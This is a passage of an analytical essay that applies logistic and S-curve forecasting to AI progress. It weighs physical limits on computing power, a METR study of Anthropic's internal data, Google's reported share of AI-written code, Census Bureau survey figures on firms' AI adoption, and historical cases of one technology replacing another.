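Physical limits are a stronger reason to expect slower growth, because we can estimate them without fitting a curve to AI's abilities. Developers have improved AI partly by using more computing power, which takes electricity and advanced chips. If the largest AI data center used 1 gigawatt and that figure doubled every year, a single center would need about 4,100 gigawatts after 12 years, more than the world's power stations generated on average in 2025. Growth in the size of data centers has to slow long before then. Chip supply is also a limit, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and a new one takes years to build.

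A limit on electricity doesn't set a limit on AI's abilities, though, because engineers keep getting more computation from each unit of electricity, and researchers get better models from the same computation. If data centers stopped growing, AI would probably keep improving, but more slowly, much as Covid-19 cases kept growing at a slower rate in Castro and colleagues' model of a weak lockdown.

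The forum post on METR's figures describes a limit that could matter sooner. Developers at first used a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and have been raising that share quickly, so the computing power for it has grown faster than the total. The share can't exceed 100 percent, so once it is large, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicts that horizons will return to their slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027. This is a sound use of a bounded share, because the ceiling is known in advance, but the forecast is for a return to exponential growth, with horizons doubling about every eight months.

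From August to October 2026, METR's researchers looked for such limits in internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They published their report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. They said they had little confidence in this conclusion and that their understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the work. The public can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

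### AI's share of new code

Marchetti's followers would probably treat the question of how much work AI does as one of substitution, in which people and AI compete to meet the same need. Google has said that AI generated about 25 percent of its new code in October 2024, 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, and that engineers review this code.

The logits of these shares are −1.10, 0 and +1.10. If the second figure dates from October 2025, the line through the first two rises by 1.10 a year. Six months later it reaches 0.55, a share of about 63 percent. An earlier autumn date gives up to 67 percent. The usual estimate is therefore about 64 percent, some 11 points below the figure that Google announced. The logit rose as much in the last six months as in the previous year. A straight line through the percentages would have predicted 62.5 percent, nearly the same as the logistic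 curve, so we can't tell from these figures which model is better.

This substitution is unusually fast. A slope of 1.10 means a takeover time of four years, and the later slope of 2.20 means two. The fastest of Fisher and Pry's 17 cases, detergent replacing soap in Japan, took more than eight years. At the later slope, AI's share would pass 90 percent around October 2026 and 99 percent near the end of 2027.

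These three figures are weak evidence, however, because they are rounded, they come from a company that sells AI, and Google may not have counted AI-generated code the same way each time. In 2024 most of that code came from tools that completed a line as an engineer typed, while newer systems write whole programs from a description. Engineers could also keep writing some code themselves, such as safety-critical code, just as aircraft tires still use natural rubber.

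The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure its share of programmers' work. If Google now produces three times as much new code as in October 2024, its engineers still write as much by hand as they did then, even though the handwritten share has fallen from three-quarters to a quarter. Marchetti made the same point about old fuels.

### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows much slower adoption. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. About 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent two years later. The Bureau then changed the question to cover AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. On the new question, about 18 percent said yes at the end of 2025 and about 22 percent eight months later.

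| Measure | Change in share | Slope a year | Takeover time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's new code, 2024 to 2025 | 25 to 50 percent | 1.10 | 4 |
| Google's new code, 2025 to 2026 | 50 to 75 percent | 2.20 | 2 |
| Firms, old question | 3.7 to 10 percent | 0.53 | 8 |
| Firms, new question | 18 to 22 percent | 0.38 | 12 |

Joining the two Census series makes the share of firms using AI appear to jump from 10 to 18 percent in about three months. That is a logistic slope of about 2.7 a year, faster than anything at Google, but the jump comes entirely from the new wording. Within each series, the slope is modest and may be falling, although eight months of data can't establish that. If the new series keeps its slope, half of American firms will be using AI by about the beginning of 2030.

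The Census series resembles Mansfield's counts of firms, since a bakery that uses AI to write one advertisement counts as much as a bank that uses it in every department. The series also includes many small businesses that have little use for AI. Google's figure instead measures how much of the work AI does within one company, where the engineers are specialists and the company builds the tools. The gap between the Census and Google figures fits the old finding that profits largely determine how fast an innovation spreads.

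### Where the energy and transport record applies

The record of cars and air traffic is most relevant to the curves for time horizons, because in both cases a forecaster estimated a ceiling from unfinished growth. Nakicenovic inferred a ceiling for air traffic from a slowdown, and traffic later exceeded it fourfold. Ge and her co-authors based their ceiling on about 14 months of nearly straight-line growth, and Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded it about fourfold in the month their paper appeared. Their forecast failed much sooner because AI models improve much faster than air traffic grows.

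The same record is also a reason to be cautious about extending the exponential. An S-curve that flattened too early doesn't show that a trend will continue. Exponential extrapolations for American road vehicles and solar power both gave more than twice the actual figure.

Fisher and Pry's record is the relevant one for AI's share of code or of firms. It supports expecting a share that has passed a few percent to keep rising for a while, but it gives good reason to doubt that the share will reach 100 percent. The energy forecasts also show that changes in relative cost can move a share off its projected trend. AI companies change their prices often, and customers can go back to doing the work themselves if checking AI's work costs more. Margarine lost its lead over butter after half a century, but software can lose customers much sooner.

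The analogy is weakest for those of the school's curves that were steady because equipment such as power stations is replaced slowly. A company can switch to a new AI model in a day. Car ownership also has a rough natural limit, since a person can drive only one car at a time. Nobody has identified a similar limit for the difficulty of the problems a machine can solve, except on a test with a fixed number of questions.

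Unlike coal or cars, AI can help to improve itself. In the logistic equation, relative growth falls with every increase in W, so the equation can't describe a technology whose progress speeds up its own development. METR's study of Anthropic found signs of this. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from the use of AI.

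METR itself considers the estimate uncertain. It uses tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. One jump would look like the start of another S-curve, while a lasting increase in the rate would rule out a single logistic curve for the years measured so far.
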